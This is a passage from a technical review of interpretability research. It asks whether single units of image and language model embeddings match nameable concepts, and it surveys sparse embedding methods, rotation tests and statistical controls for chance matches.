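On ImageNet, Sparse CLIP's margin over the baseline is about twice that of the SAEs, although all the margins are small. The SAEs also came from other groups and worked on other CLIP models, so several differences could contribute to the gap. More importantly, the units of standard CLIP have no Clarity score, so Sparse CLIP is compared with standard CLIP on accuracy but only with SAEs on interpretability. A Clarity score for standard CLIP would not be very informative, because a dense unit exceeds the very low activation threshold on a large share of all images. A high Clarity score shows only that a unit's images resemble one another as measured by a similar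 model, not that the unit matches a concept people can name.

These units are easier to name than usual because they also respond to text. Qin and colleagues fed 98,619 English words to the text encoder and labelled each unit with the words that activated it most. They report that, for most units, these words fitted the images that activated the unit most. The "cat" and "dog" units responded to photographs, logos and the written word. A "British" unit responded to pictures of banknotes, buildings and food, and its top words were mostly names of cities. Other units matched concepts less cleanly. One combined dog roses with rose hips, and another shifted during training from "goatee" to Ryan Gosling and then to David Beckham.

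They also tested whether the units affect a language model's answers. They attached the image encoder to the language model, asked it for the main subject of ImageNet pictures, and changed the embedding before it reached the language model. Setting the top units for the correct label to zero moved the answers away from that label, and raising the top units for another label moved the answers towards that one. Changing one or two units was enough to steer the answer, but raising many of them strongly often made the output degenerate.

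This is some of the best evidence that single units can match nameable concepts, but much of the match comes from the captions. CLIP's training makes the embeddings of a picture and its caption similar, and two non-negative embeddings can be similar only if they share active units. Training thus rewards units that respond both to a thing and to the words for it. The captions play the role that labels play in supervised learning, and a model trained only on images has no equivalent.

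### A target with zeros built in

Kuang and colleagues' method, Rectified LpJEPA, uses no captions. It puts a ReLU on the projector output and replaces LeJEPA's Gaussian target with a distribution that produces exact zeros. The method samples each unit's target value independently from a symmetric distribution with centre μ and spread σ, then sets negative values to zero. A parameter p sets the shape of the symmetric distribution, which is Gaussian at p = 2 and the more sharply peaked Laplace at p = 1. During training, the method projects a batch of embeddings and a batch of target samples onto random directions, sorts both sets of values and penalises the gaps between them.

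A unit is active whenever the draw is above zero, so the expected number of active units among d is

d · Φₚ(μ/σ),

where Φₚ(x) is the share of the standard curve that lies below x. With 2,048 units and μ = 0, half of them, or 1,024, should be active. With a Gaussian curve, σ = 1 and μ = −2.5, the number falls to about 13. The table sets the share that the formula predicts beside the share measured on ImageNet-100, with probe accuracy for both layers.

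| Target | Predicted active | Measured active | Encoder accuracy | Projector accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, μ = 1 | 84% | 87% | 85.1% | 80.5% |
| Gaussian, μ = 0 | 50% | 73% | 85.1% | 80.0% |
| Laplace, μ = 0 | 50% | 69% | 84.7% | 80.4% |
| Laplace, μ = −3 | 0.7% | 1.0% | 82.7% | 71.9% |
| Gaussian, μ = −2.5 | 0.6% | 2.2% | 82.0% | 67.8% |
| LeJEPA (no ReLU) | 100% | 100% | 84.8% | 79.5% |

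The formula predicts the direction of change, but these models have clearly more active units than their targets specify. Training therefore reaches the target only approximately, although Kuang and colleagues describe the agreement with the formula as close.

Accuracy declined slowly as the share of zeros rose, and fell sharply only above about 95%. The two sparsest models in the table are beyond that point, and they lose accuracy mostly in the projector output, where the zeros are. NCL's projector output keeps more accuracy at similar sparsity. In a shorter run on the full ImageNet, the rectified target with μ = 0 also trailed VICReg, with 58.0% accuracy compared with 60.5%. Adding projections along the embedding's own main directions of variation closed that gap.

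Unlike the isotropic Gaussian, the new target depends on the direction of the axes. With two units and μ = 0, a quarter of the embeddings should be (0, 0), half should lie exactly on one of the two axes, and a quarter should lie between the axes. Rotating the embeddings by 45 degrees would move that half off the axes, so the embeddings would no longer fit the target. Zheng and colleagues note that a Laplace distribution also breaks the Gaussian's rotational symmetry.

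However, the target sets how often a unit is active, not which images activate it. A unit that responds to both dogs and bridges can meet it just as well as one that responds only to dogs. Kuang and colleagues do not score units against concepts. They find that pairs of units are less dependent on each other than in VICReg, and they examine which images have similar embeddings. For a picture of a cat lying on a laptop, the sparsest model retrieved laptops, but it retrieved cats after they cropped the picture to the cat. This suggests that a very sparse embedding represents the stronger of two objects and largely leaves out the other, but it isn't evidence about single units. So far, the experiments show that an image embedding can be sparse with little loss of performance, but whether its units match concepts remains untested.

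### Sparse codes for a finished model

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Matryoshka*, leave the trained model alone. Their method, contrastive sparse representation (CSR), takes a frozen embedding v and computes a longer list

z = ReLU(TopK(W(v − b) + c)),

where TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. For a ResNet-50, v has 2,048 numbers and z has 8,192. To the usual SAE loss, CSR adds the non-negative contrastive loss, which pushes the codes of different inputs apart and reduces the number of entries that never activate.

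CSR is meant for fast search. With eight active entries per image, a search for the most similar training image found one of the right ImageNet class in 67.8% of cases, compared with 71.2% for the full embedding. A plain SAE reached 67.1%, so the contrastive term adds little here. The rival method in the paper's title, Matryoshka learning, trains the first few units of an embedding to work on their own, and its first eight units reached 62.2%. CSR picks a different eight out of 8,192 units for each image, and the choice of units carries much of the information, so these results don't mean that the same eight units would be enough to describe ImageNet.

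Text embeddings with 32 active entries sorted banking queries almost as well as the full 4,096 entries did (91.0% against 92.2%). But they were worse at retrieving scientific evidence, where a standard ranking score fell from 77.9 to 71.2.

Wen and colleagues cite NCL's uniqueness theorem as a guarantee that the entries of their codes are disentangled. The theorem assumes that the two members of each pair are drawn independently from the same latent class, whereas the loss in their paper pairs each code with itself. They do not test the entries against concepts, and their ImageNet embeddings come from classifiers trained with labels.

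A clear CSR entry would not make the original units clearer, because each entry measures a direction in the original embedding and the method works equally well with any choice of axes. If one rotates the embedding v to Rv, replacing W with WRᵀ and b with Rb gives exactly the same list z. Constraints during training can change what the model's own units mean, whereas sparse coding after training builds new units for concepts that may lie in directions of the embedding.

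The follow-up study, *CSRv2* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found a limit to this. About 70% of CSR's entries never activate when k = 4, and about 90% when k = 2. Only the selected entries receive a gradient, so an entry that drops out early can't recover. Starting with k = 64 and lowering it slowly during training kept many more active. Guo, Wang and colleagues also replaced the self-supervised pairs with pairs from the same labelled class, because with so few active entries CSR tended to use them for features that later tasks did not need. Together with retraining the whole model, these changes cut the share of entries that never activate to about 20% and raised accuracy on text by 14% at k = 2. The need for labels suggests that, with very few active entries, self-supervised training did not reliably choose the distinctions that people care about.

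### What each constraint leaves free

The constraints are weakest in a model that only predicts one embedding from another. As *Social-JEPA* (2026) explains, if the prediction is perfect, any invertible matrix can transform the embeddings and the loss will stay at zero, provided the predictor changes to match. Decorrelation rules out stretching but not rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that matched examples from two models can reveal the rotation between their embeddings, but this only aligns one model with the other and doesn't identify meaningful axes in either.

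Unless otherwise noted, the accuracies in the table are for a linear probe on the encoder output, measured on ImageNet-100 by Kuang and colleagues.

| Constraint | Rotations it still permits | Evidence about single units | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All, and any other invertible linear map | The loss gives no reason to expect meaningful units | Collapse unless something else prevents it |
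| Unit length (SimCLR) | All | Top images of projector units mix categories; people can name some encoder units | 83.4% |
| Decorrelation (VICReg) | All, once the units are uncorrelated with equal variance | Low correlation, which does not separate meanings | 84.2% |
| Isotropic Gaussian (LeJEPA) | All | Klindt and colleagues recover simulated factors from all units together, not from single ones | 84.8% |
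| Non-negativity (NCL, Sparse CLIP) | Only reorderings if every unit is sometimes active alone; otherwise some small rotations | Purer top images in NCL; nameable units in Sparse CLIP, with help from captions | 82.6% for NCL; Sparse CLIP matches standard CLIP on classification and loses on retrieval |
| Simplex | Reorderings within groups and swaps of whole groups if the groups are sharp; more if they are soft | Related classes share units with large probe weights | Gains of 1.7 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, with many more parameters |
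| Rectified sparse target | Only reorderings, if the embedding fits the target exactly | Sparsity and weaker dependence between units; no test against concepts | 85.1% with 27% zeros, 82.0% with 98% zeros |

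## Do a model's own axes match concepts better than rotated axes?

If rotating the embeddings doesn't change the loss, the loss gives no reason to expect single units to be meaningful. An activation function or an optimiser may still favour certain axes, but theory doesn't predict how strongly. Researchers can measure this by rotating a trained model's embeddings and checking whether single units then match concepts less well.

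### How the rotation test works

The test starts with a matrix X of embeddings for many labelled inputs, with one row per input and one column per unit. The researcher scores every unit against every concept and combines the scores into one result, such as the number of concepts that at least one unit matches.

Next, the researcher draws a random rotation Q, usually by filling a square matrix with normally distributed numbers and then adjusting the columns one at a time so that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. This makes every rotation equally likely. The researcher scores the columns of XQ as before, ideally for several rotations, and compares the results with the native result.

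The rotated embedding is a good control because it has the same number of units, the same labels and the same distances between inputs, and a linear probe does equally well on it. Searching thousands of units for the best match raises the scores of both embeddings by luck, so luck alone should not produce a consistent gap between them.

Some studies also apply partial rotations. Any rotation consists of turns in mutually perpendicular planes, each by its own angle. The partial rotation Q^α multiplies all these angles by α, so α = 0 changes nothing and α = 1 gives the full rotation. In the earlier example with red and round images, the full rotation was 45 degrees in a single plane. The correlation of unit 1 with "red" is 1 at α = 0, 0.92 at α = 0.5 and 0.71 at α = 1. Its AUROC is still 1 at α = 0.5, so a small rotation can lower the correlation without changing the AUROC.

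Without the rotated comparison, a high unit score is weak evidence about the axes, because in some embeddings almost any direction matches the concept. Suppose a concept corresponds exactly to one direction of a 2,048-unit embedding, which carries half of the total variance, and the other directions share the rest equally. After a random rotation, a typical unit has a correlation of about 0.56 with the concept, and the best unit reaches about 0.96, compared with only about 0.08 in the earlier example, where all directions had equal variance. A researcher who scored only the native units of such an embedding could find an excellent match and wrongly credit the axes.

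### Network Dissection

The test comes from *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), the conference paper that introduced the overlap score described earlier. The team merged five existing datasets into one labelled collection of images. Most labels outline exact regions, and one pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg counts towards "cat", "leg" and "black".

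Bau and colleagues describe two possible reasons why units match concepts. Either concepts appear along most directions, so any set of axes would match some of them, or training produces special axes that match concepts. If the first explanation is right, rotating the axes would produce different matches, but about as many.

Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of conv5, the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained with labels to recognise 205 kinds of place. They counted unique detectors, the different concepts that at least one unit matched with an IoU above 0.04. A random rotation left 80% fewer of them, and the number fell gradually as the rotation increased. This is much stronger evidence than Szegedy and colleagues' finding that the images that most activate a random direction look coherent, because it relies on a score rather than judgement by eye. The two findings are compatible,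 since the rotated layer still had a fifth as many detectors.

The 80% figure may exaggerate how far the scores fell, because a unit whose IoU drops from 0.05 to 0.035 loses only 30% of its score but is no longer counted. The labels are also imperfect. For 194 of the 256 units, human raters had agreed with an earlier human-written description. Among these units, raters accepted 91% of the human descriptions but only 71% of the Network Dissection labels. Labeling errors should affect native and rotated units alike, so they make the count noisier but don't explain the fall.

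### Self-supervised networks in 2017

Bau and colleagues also dissected ten AlexNets trained without human labels, on tasks that included solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, colouring grey images, putting video frames in order and predicting the sound that accompanied a frame. These networks had many units that matched textures but few that matched objects. The team's explanation is that units come to represent whatever the task requires. The sound network had some detectors for people and cars, which make noise. The colouring network, which received only grey images, had almost no colour detectors.

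The team scored these ten networks only on their native axes, so we can't tell from the counts whether random directions would match textures as often as the native axes do. The networks also predate SimCLR and the other methods in this report, so they provide little evidence about contrastive embeddings.

When Bau and colleagues trained linear classifiers to recognise human actions from networks' last convolutional layers, accuracy was higher for networks with more object detectors. The number of detectors and the accuracy probably both reflect how much a network has learned about objects. The correlation does not mean that the detectors caused the accuracy, because rotation removes most detectors without changing a linear classifier's accuracy.

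Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using its mean and spread over a batch, considerably reduced the number of detectors in the place network, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suggest, only as an intuition, that it makes rotating the axes easier during training. This may not be right, because batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and so itself depends on the axes. ResNets also use batch normalisation, yet they had more detectors than any other architecture in the comparison. However, a ResNet has far more units in its last layer, which may explain some of the difference, since tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5 also produced more detectors.

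### Removing the activation function

If activation functions make a model's own axes special, removing an activation function should remove those axes' advantage over rotated ones. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out the theory behind this prediction and tested it in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*.

For a given activation function σ, they looked for every invertible matrix A that has a partner B such that

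σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for all z.

Applying A before the activation function has the same effect as applying B after it, so the next layer can compensate for the change. For ReLU, A can only reorder the units and multiply each by a positive number. Without an activation function, A can be any invertible matrix, so no axis is special.

Godfrey and colleagues repeated the rotation test of Bau and colleagues on the block outputs of three image networks trained with labels on ImageNet. The first was a standard ResNet-50, in which each block adds its result to its input and passes the sum through a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 they trained without that last ReLU. The third was ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network that also has no activation function at this point. As the rotation grew, the share of units that matched a concept fell in the standard ResNet-50, stayed the same in the modified one,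 and rose in ConvNeXt.

The two ResNets give the clearest evidence that the ReLU matters, because they were designed to differ only in that respect. However, both networks without the ReLU had far fewer matching units before rotation, which could hide a small decline. The low starting point can't explain the rise in ConvNeXt. That rise is puzzling because none of the three views predicts that native axes would match concepts worse than random ones.

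Among self-supervised encoders, this result suggests that SimCLR's ResNet-50, which keeps the ReLU, may have axes that match concepts better than rotated axes do. Vision transformers are less likely to show this advantage because their output, like ConvNeXt's, lacks the ReLU. Labels may also have contributed to the advantage in the standard ResNet-50, and this experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the ReLU.

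### Do different networks share the same axes?

Researchers can also test whether a model's axes are special without using concept labels. They train two networks from different random starting weights and check whether each unit in one has a counterpart in the other. If the axes were arbitrary, the two networks would have different axes, and their units would match no better than rotated ones.

The simplest score matches each unit with its most correlated unit in the other network and averages the correlations. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, show that this score can make a wide network look similar to networks that have nothing in common with each other, because it has more units to match. In their example, two networks of three units each score 0 against each other, but both score a perfect 1 against a third network with six units.

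Their alternative limits how much matching each unit can take part in. Let xᵢ be the responses of unit i in the first network and yⱼ those of unit j in the second, scaled so that xᵢ·yⱼ is their correlation. The soft matching score is the largest possible value of

Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ xᵢ·yⱼ,

where the weights Pᵢⱼ are not negative, each of the Nₓ units in the first network has a total weight of 1/Nₓ, and each of the Nᵧ units in the second has a total of 1/Nᵧ. For networks of equal size, this equals the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. Khosla and Williams report that the responses of single units recur above chance level in deep layers of artificial networks and in brains.

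Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another through a link that could only reorder and rescale units. The combined network lost less than 10% in accuracy at all but one layer. With an unrestricted linear link, it lost almost no accuracy. Many units thus seem to have rough counterparts in another network, but a better match requires combinations of units.

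Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, are more sceptical. They trained pairs of ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10 and matched their units one-to-one to maximise the correlation between them. If wide networks settled on one set of axes, this correlation should have approached 1 as the networks widened, but it stayed nearly constant even when they were 32 times as wide. Except in the narrowest networks, the units of two trained networks matched less well than those of two untrained ones.

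In another experiment, Brown and colleagues rotated the values in a trained layer just before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. The later layers could not undo the rotation. When they did this to one layer after another, the network performed about as badly as one whose early layers had random weights. They conclude that not every set of axes works, but many different sets work equally well. This fits the theory, because ReLU makes rotating a finished network harmful but does not determine which axes the network learns in training.

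The comparison with untrained networks is weaker evidence against shared axes. Two networks can match less well after training because their embeddings have become less similar overall, regardless of their axes. Only a rotated control can distinguish an overall loss of similarity from a loss of shared axes, and the study did not apply one to the paired networks. Brown and colleagues also found that sharing only the first two blocks made the later units of two networks match much better, in both ConvNeXt and vision transformers. Part of the variation between networks may therefore come from early layers that happen to start with different weights.

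### Vision, hearing and the brain

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025; full study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) looked for shared axes in people's brains and in networks trained on natural images and sounds. The axes were consistent between people, between networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain areas and networks for the same sense. They also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring than alternatives, and improve generalisation under biologically realistic constraints.

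Shared axes make it unlikely that a network's units are an accident of its starting weights, though people may not be able to name those axes. The networks also had different learning objectives, so one particular training task can't fully explain the shared axes.

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested whether such axes improve performance. They trained 180 small networks to classify CIFAR-10 images while pushing one layer either towards or away from the units of a reference network. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate (p < 0.0001), and the difference was larger in deeper layers. They measured alignment by soft matching, which falls when two embeddings differ in either their axes or their geometry, so a network pushed away from the reference may have learned a worse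 representation altogether. A fairer test would hold the distances between images constant and change only the axes.

Studies disagree somewhat about how closely networks resemble the brain. *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity observed in artificial neural networks* reports that people's brains match each other very closely. In brain regions selective for faces, bodies and places, the median correlation between people's average responses to 515 images was 0.98 to 1.01 after correction for noise, which can push values slightly above 1. It concludes that selectivity in artificial networks is different. This doesn't directly contradict Khosla and colleagues, because a network's axes can match a person's brain better than rotated axes do and still match it much less closely than another person's brain does. Robinson (2025) adds that whether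 brain-like specialised neurons emerge depends on properties of training and not strictly on architecture.

### Twelve language models

The most thorough rotation test so far is *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, by de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues. It covers twelve language models from six families, including GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mamba, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers studied the residual stream, which has no activation function on each unit that could explain an advantage of the native axes.

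For the comparison between models, they recorded each model's average response to 627 sentences. They left out the first token, whose values were orders of magnitude larger than the rest in most models and had inflated the results. They paired each unit in one model with the unit in the other that correlated most strongly with it, positively or negatively, on 60% of the sentences. The score is the average correlation of these pairs on a separate 20%. Using separate sentences matters because a pair that correlated strongly by chance will usually correlate less on new ones. This simple kind of matching favours wide networks, but rotation doesn't change a network's width, so the bias should not affect the comparison with rotated axes.

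All twelve comparisons used Pythia-160M as the reference, and one compared it with a copy trained from a different random start. The average correlation was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027). These correlations account for about 7% and 6% of a unit's variance, respectively. The copy matched best, at 0.30, but the advantage of native over rotated axes was no larger for it than for the other models.

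The native axes did better than the rotated axes in all twelve comparisons, which gives p = 0.0005. This is the lowest p-value the test can give with twelve comparisons, 2 × (1/2)¹². It reflects only the consistency of the result and would be the same if every difference were ten times smaller. The comparisons also share a reference model, so they are not fully independent. The native axes are almost certainly special in these models, but the effect on this measure is small.

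The team also scored units against properties that people can name. Some are labels for whether a phrase is well formed, such as "caterpillars, and other insects" versus "caterpillars, and other gems". Others are people's ratings of 13,372 words, such as how strongly a word relates to touch or how pleasant it is. The table gives the native axes' average advantage in correlation, and the correlation after the best rotation the researchers found.

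| Property | Native minus random | Models with an advantage | Best rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Correct grammar (12 tests) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct category for a noun | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

All five advantages remain statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, and they vary with layer depth. For invented words, the advantage was 0.019 a quarter of the way through the models and 0.084 in the last layer. Among the grammar tests, it was largest for irregular forms and agreement, and smallest for rules that concern only sentence structure.

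De Varda and colleagues searched for the best rotation by starting from the native axes and improving the score step by step. They wrote the rotation as Q = exp(S), where Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so an ordinary optimiser can search freely. The best rotation beat the native axes in all twelve models on every comparison, and by a wide margin for the named properties. They therefore call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning better than random but far from ideal.

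The wide margin is partly expected, because some rotation can always turn an axis towards a probe's direction. The researchers also fitted one rotation to all the properties together and lost at most 0.015 on any of them, but the properties amount to only 23 separate targets in a space with hundreds of axes. The result confirms that combinations of units carry much more information about these properties than the best single unit does, but it doesn't show that a single rotation could give every concept its own axis.

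The models also matched brain activity slightly better on their native axes. In fMRI recordings of people reading the same sentences, the average correlation with the most reliable language-selective points fell from 0.065 to 0.054 after rotation in one experiment, and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. With all language-selective points included, the native axes scored about a third of the way from the random score to the best score in both experiments.

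### Sparse readouts and the effect of training

De Varda and colleagues also fitted linear models that predict each property from all units together, and measured the kurtosis of the weights, which is high when a few weights are much larger than the others. In every language model, kurtosis was higher on the native axes than after random rotations, so information about a property is less evenly spread over the native units than over rotated ones. However, kurtosis doesn't measure how accurately the few units with the largest weights would predict the property on their own.

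The advantage of the native axes grows during training. The team compared pairs of Pythia models that differed in their random starting weights and data order, at five sizes and 29 points in training. Before training, the average advantage was 0.003, indistinguishable from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and it had grown at all five sizes. Most of the increase came after the first 30,000 of 143,000 steps. The architecture alone therefore contributes little here, and something in training slowly builds the advantage.

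These results also bear on Brown and colleagues' finding that trained networks can match each other less well than untrained ones. In all but the smallest Pythia models, the matching score peaked after roughly 500 to 2,000 steps, then dropped and only partly recovered. The original axes' advantage over rotated axes kept growing slowly throughout, so a weaker match between two networks does not imply that this advantage has shrunk.

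De Varda and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that Adam may lead some units of the residual stream to receive most of their input from a few MLP neurons and so respond to the same things as those neurons. Nalagatla found no such link between neurons and stream units in DINOv2, which casts some doubt on this explanation, at least for vision transformers.

De Varda and colleagues report that the native axes come much closer to the best rotation in vision networks and sensory areas of the brain than in language models. They wonder whether language requires more sharing of units, since one hidden state must represent grammar, word meaning and context together. A simpler explanation is that convolutional networks usually apply an activation function to each unit at almost every layer. Comparing language and vision at the same kind of layer would help distinguish between the two explanations.

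### Special directions that are not the native axes

Some statistical tests detect only whether an embedding has any special directions of the kind ICA estimates. A positive result on CLIP embeddings, for example, would show that rotating them changes their distribution, but the special directions might not line up with CLIP's own units.

ICA found special directions in the embedding of OpenPhenom, a microscope model. But for most genes, the model's original units did worse than randomly rotated ones, although rescaling may account for part of that. Finding special directions in an embedding therefore doesn't show that its units are meaningful.

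### An experiment that would settle the matter

Godfrey and colleagues varied the activation function but trained with labels. Bau and colleagues compared networks trained on different self-supervised tasks, without running the rotation test on them. Combining the two designs would distinguish between the three views. One could train a ResNet-50 on the same images with each of SimCLR, VICReg, LeJEPA and NCL, add a version of SimCLR without the encoder's final ReLU, and run the rotation test on the encoder and projector outputs of each network.

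A useful summary would be

(native − random) / (best − random),

which is 0 if the native axes are no better than random ones and 1 if no rotation can improve on them. The table gives the values that a strong form of each view would predict.

| Output | Concepts lie only in directions | Activation functions make units meaningful | The constraint in the loss decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR projector, linear last layer | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
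| NCL projector, ReLU at the end | Near 0 | Clearly positive | Clearly positive |
| SimCLR encoder, ReLU at the end | Near 0 | Clearly positive | Near 0 |
| SimCLR encoder without the final ReLU | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

The ordinary SimCLR encoder is the most informative case, because the last two views differ on it and its output is the one people use. Training it once with LARS and once with Adam would show how much the optimiser adds.

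Class consistency would be a poor score for comparing the original and rotated axes, because rotation turns NCL's zeros into nonzero values, which would lower its consistency even if the units' meaning played no part. Correlation on held-out images avoids this problem. The labels should include textures, backgrounds and broad categories as well as object classes, or a unit that matches "grass" would count as a failure.

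The units also need equal variance before the rotation. Suppose a concept corresponds exactly to a unit with variance 1, and an unrelated unit has variance 100. After a 45-degree rotation, the concept's correlation with either new unit is only about 0.10, because nearly all of the new units' variance comes from the unrelated unit. With equal variances, the correlation would be 0.71. Without this step, rotated axes could match concepts worse merely because the original units differ in scale.

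Each version would need several training runs, because a large number of images can't make up for having only one network. The researchers should also decide in advance how large an advantage would matter. A difference like 0.27 versus 0.25 would be enough to reject the idea that the axes are arbitrary, but would give people little reason to read concepts from single units.

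## Could a match between a unit and a concept be chance?

The rotation test compares one whole set of axes with another, and chance affects both sets equally. A claim about one unit, such as "unit 1,204 is the dog unit", lacks this control for chance. Researchers usually find such a unit by searching thousands of units, often against hundreds of concepts, and the best match in so large a search looks good even if no unit represents a concept.

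### How well a meaningless unit can score

Suppose a unit's values have nothing to do with a concept. On m images with the concept and n without it, the unit's AUROC is 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of

√((m + n + 1) / (12mn)).

With 50 images of each kind, the standard deviation is 0.058, so a single meaningless unit will rarely score above 0.62. But the best of 2,048 independent meaningless units typically has an AUROC of about 0.70, which is about 3.4 standard deviations above the average. The table's last column gives the score that the best of these units exceeds only 5% of the time.

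| Images with and without the concept | Standard deviation | Typical best of 2,048 | Exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 0.132 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 50 and 50 | 0.058 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| 500 and 500 | 0.018 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| 5,000 and 5,000 | 0.006 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Adding concepts makes the problem worse. With 1,000 unrelated concepts and 50 images of each kind, every meaningless unit would score about 0.69 on its best-matching concept, and the best pair overall would score about 0.78. A researcher who labeled each unit with its top concept would have a plausible name for all 2,048. Real units are correlated, so they behave like a smaller number of independent ones, and the highest scores expected by chance are slightly lower.

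Luck also inflates the scores of units that do track a concept. If 100 units each have a true AUROC of 0.65, the best of them will score about 0.79 on a sample of this size.

### Scoring the winner on new examples

The simplest remedy is to choose the unit on one set of images and score it on another. A unit that matched the concept only by chance then scores 0.5 on average, however many units were compared. De Varda and colleagues did this when they matched units between language models.

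*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) labelled 64 neurons of an image network using a dataset of scenes, then tested each label on pictures from Google Images. It counted a label as confirmed if the neuron was active on at least 80% of the pictures that fitted it, and 32 labels passed. This threshold does not account for how often the neuron is active on other pictures. The "snowy mountain" neuron was active on 95% of snowy mountain pictures but also on 53% of others, and a neuron that was always active would have scored 100%. When the study compared activations on fitting and other pictures, 29 of the 32 neurons still showed a significant difference.

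Instead of setting images aside, one can calculate how far the measured scores could be from the true ones. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the search for a label as a learning problem, in which the concept is fitted to the unit instead of the other way round. For one unit, a list of |C| concepts and n images, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, every AUROC is within

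√( log(2|C|/δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) )

of its true value, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. With 1,000 concepts, 500 images of each kind and δ = 0.05, this margin is 0.15. The guarantee is cautious, since luck alone would take the best score only to about 0.56.

For a rare concept, the number of images that show it matters far more than the total. ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 photographs but only 50 per class, and the margin there is 0.33. In simulations by Yan and colleagues, plain accuracy settled on its true value faster than AUROC, IoU, precision or recall, but it is a poor score for rare concepts. Their simulated unit for a rare concept detected 90% of cases and had an accuracy of 95.1%, while a unit that was never active would have reached 99.9%.

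Yan and colleagues also draw repeated random samples from the images, find the best label in each sample, and collect these labels into a set that should contain the true label with a chosen probability. If the best label keeps switching between "dog" and "carpet", the data can't support either label.

### Shuffled labels and corrections for many tests

Researchers can also measure the effect of chance directly by shuffling the labels among the images. Each shuffle breaks any link between labels and units but preserves the correlations between units. The researcher records the best score over all units in each shuffle, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and accepts the best real score only if it exceeds 95% of the best shuffled scores. For 2,048 independent units and 50 images of each kind, the threshold would be about 0.73, as in the table. It would be lower for correlated units, and the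 shuffling procedure accounts for this automatically.

The shuffle must account for how the images were collected. Neighbouring frames of a video look alike, so 1,000 frames from ten videos provide much less evidence than 1,000 separate photographs. Shuffling single frames treats them as independent, which makes the threshold for a match too low.

Researchers who want to accept many units, not just the best one, need to correct for the number of tests. If they test 2,048 meaningless units at the usual 5% level, about 100 will pass by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each unit needs a p-value below 0.000024. This keeps the chance of any false match below 5%, but it also rejects many real matches that are weak.

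*Discovering Concepts in Learned Representations using Statistical Inference and Interactive Visualization* (Janik and Sankaran, 2022) uses a less strict method from genetics, where researchers screen thousands of genes for a link to a disease. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of J tests from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × j/J, where j is its position in the list. It accepts that test and all those before it. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the accepted matches are false on average. With 2,048 units, the 100th smallest p-value only has to be 0.0024 or less for the first 100 matches to be accepted.

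Janik and Sankaran screened directions in a small network with 20 hidden units. One version of their method compares each candidate direction with other random directions and passes it only if it stands out from them. A similar comparison would suit single units, because it would test them against other directions as well as against chance.

*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) applies this idea to groups of neurons. For each of 72 labels, the study compared how well the selected neurons and five random sets of the same size steered the model towards the label. The selected neurons differed significantly from the random sets for 43 labels, and for 42 after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, so most of these results are not a product of testing many labels. But a selected set no better than the five random ones would still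 come first one time in six, so the low p-values depend on assumptions about how random sets vary.

Corrections for multiple comparisons don't measure how strong a match is. With 5,000 images that show a concept and 5,000 that don't, an AUROC of 0.52 has a p-value of about 0.0005, although the unit is almost useless for recognising the concept. In large samples, many units will pass even a strict test for many concepts.

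### The Mann–Whitney test in INVERT

INVERT, the method in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, labels a unit with the concept, or the combination of concepts joined by "and", "or" and "not", that gives the highest AUROC. Multiplying an AUROC by the number of inputs with the concept and the number without it gives the Mann–Whitney U statistic, which has a known distribution when a unit's values are unrelated to the concept. INVERT can therefore compute a p-value for every label without shuffling.

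In one example, a poor label for a unit had a p-value of 0.35, while all of INVERT's labels had p-values below 0.005. These low p-values are weaker evidence against chance than they seem, because INVERT chooses the best label before running the test. A meaningless unit tested against 1,000 unrelated classes would have a more than 99% chance of getting a p-value below 0.005 for at least one class. On ImageNet's validation set, the best class for such a unit would have an AUROC of about 0.63.

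The scores are much better evidence than the p-values. One unit in a ResNet-18 had an AUROC of 0.96 for "recreational vehicle, trailer truck or garbage truck", a combination that covers about 150 images. Even the best of ten billion unrelated combinations of that size would reach only about 0.65 by chance.

The same study tested INVERT on the output units of image classifiers, whose correct labels are known. INVERT picked the right class out of 1,000 for 73% to 87% of units, compared with about 19% for Network Dissection. So INVERT usually finds the right label when there is one, but this test doesn't measure how often it gives a confident label to a unit with no clear meaning.

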